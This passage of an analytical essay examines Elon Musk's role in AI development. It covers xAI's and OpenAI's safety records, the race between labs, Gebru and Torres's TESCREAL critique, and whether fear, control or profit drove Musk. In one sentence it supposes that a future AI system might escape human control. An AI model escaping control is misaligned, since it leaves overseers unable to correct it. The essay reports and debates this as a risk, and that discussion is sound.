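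xAI fails the test of better conduct on the available evidence, since FLI ranked it behind six competitors. OpenAI is harder to judge. It employed some of the best-known safety researchers of its time, but Dario Amodei and several others left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which FLI now ranks first. Sutskever later did much the same. Anyone who distrusts the existing developers can use the same argument for joining the race, and each person who acts on it adds another competitor.

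Musk had no lasting control over OpenAI, whose board he left after little more than two years. His control of xAI is secure, so the company's approach to safety depends on him. Zvi (2025), in *AI #132 Part 2*, complained that xAI "follows the whims of Musk". A reader replied that this might be a good thing, because Musk presumably doesn't want to die and could stop the company in a crisis, whereas nobody may be able to redirect a large bureaucracy. Yudkowsky's essay lends this some support, since Yudkowsky thinks Demis Hassabis would lose his job if he tried to shut down Google DeepMind. Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes, so he faces no such threat. But his control would help only if he recognised the danger in time and was willing to fall behind, and xAI's releases so far give little sign that he would.

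Yudkowsky criticized OpenAI most harshly for its effect on other developers, writing in a 2021 tweet that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He believed that people working on advanced AI had begun to cooperate, and that Musk had turned a shared danger into a contest over who would own the technology. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more narrowly that a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and that OpenAI's published results could help create other competitors that cared less about safety.

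The narrower argument is better supported. There was little cooperation for Musk to destroy, since he and Page had already fallen out and Google's safety council had met only once. People in the field told Alexander in 2015 that competition was increasing, and he thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation". OpenAI joined a race that was already under way, but it gave Google a strong competitor, and ChatGPT drew in many more. Warnings about AI may also have contributed to the race. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next.

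xAI joined a more crowded field. When Musk's plan for another company became known in early 2023, Zvi, in *AI #2*, contrasted it with China's new restrictions on chatbots, which he hoped would keep the race from getting more intense. Grok itself has probably had little effect on the pace of the leading developers, but it is hard to maintain that xAI adds little speed when it rents computers to Google and Anthropic.

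### The charge that fear serves the builders

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the whole argument, including the goal of building human-level AI. Gebru once co-led Google's AI ethics team and now runs an independent research institute. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from eugenics about improving humanity and deciding whose lives matter most.

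Gebru and Torres argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make AI seem so powerful that the right people must build it first. In their view, this lets wealthy technologists collect money, data and power in the name of safety, and draws attention away from the people whom existing systems harm. They also argue that engineers can test whether a bridge or a medical device is safe because it has a defined use, but that nobody can do the same for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks.

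Much of this fits Musk. He called *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill, a close match for his philosophy. His fear of AI led him to found two laboratories, and he now controls one of them almost completely. xAI's risk framework focused on catastrophes while Grok was producing sexualised images of real women.

AI safety researchers have several replies. Yudkowsky, among the most frightened of them, wants to prohibit the technology rather than own it. Krakovna's essay shows that people in the field worried about concentrated power years before Gebru and Torres wrote. Yoshua Bengio, who advised FLI on its pause letter, addressed the fear of distraction in a 2024 essay, arguing that society can and should work on present harms and catastrophic risks together. And whether a future system might escape human control doesn't depend on what its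 earliest critics believed about human improvement.

These replies defend the fear of extinction better than the decision to build. Justifying a new company also requires the four premises, and Musk's companies have done badly on several of them. Yudkowsky, Gebru and Torres would all have told Musk not to start xAI, though they disagree about almost everything else.

Torres has also questioned what some of these researchers want to save. In "final extinction", humanity dies out and leaves no successors, while in "terminal extinction", it dies out but something it created survives. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of caring only about final extinction. The charge is harder to apply to Musk, who sided with humanity in his quarrel with Page.

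### Fear, control or profit

Musk might have acted from sincere fear of AI, a wish to control it, or commercial interest. Most of the best-known events fit all three motives, so people who already have a view of him can find support for it in almost anything he does.

| What Musk did | Sincere fear | Desire for control | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for FLI's grants in 2015 without choosing the projects | Fits well | Fits badly | Fits badly |
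| Sought most of OpenAI's shares and initial control in 2017 | Possible | Fits well | Fits well |
| Founded xAI, sued OpenAI and bid for its assets | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Endorsed California's SB 1047 in 2024 | Fits well | Possible | Fits badly |
| Kept over 80% of SpaceX's votes | Possible | Fits well | Possible |
| Rented computers to Google and Anthropic | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits well |

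The early evidence favours fear of AI as Musk's motive. He received no shares for his gifts to FLI or OpenAI, and he was warning about AI before he had a laboratory to promote. The Verge reported in 2020 that he also wanted governments to regulate all advanced AI, including Tesla's. But these acts required little sacrifice from someone of his wealth, and donors can gain reputation and influence from giving. His actions show that he was worried, but not how much he would give up because of it.

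A desire for control explains Musk's demands in 2017 better than a desire for profit does. If he had mainly wanted money, he could have accepted a large minority of the shares, but he also wanted to appoint most of the first directors and be chief executive. Altman testified that Musk had offered him a seat on Tesla's board if OpenAI became part of Tesla, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Altman had a stake in the case, but the emails independently show that Musk wanted OpenAI's work inside a company he ran.

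Fear and control are difficult to separate because fear can produce the wish for control. If Musk believed that the wrong owner of AI might end human life, leaving the decision to Page or Altman would have seemed reckless. His co-founders saw the weakness in this reasoning, since each of them could have said the same about him. Commercial interest is easier to identify. Fear of Google helped lead to OpenAI's founding, but neither that fear nor a wish to dominate AI explains why Musk would supply Google with computers. He may need the rent to keep xAI going, but even then, business would now be limiting how far he acts on his fear or his wish for control.

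Musk's willingness to let an independent body stop xAI from training or releasing a model could show more clearly whether he mainly fears AI or mainly wants to control it. Someone who mainly feared AI would have good reason to accept such a check on himself, while someone who mainly wanted control would refuse it. Musk has not publicly offered anyone that power.
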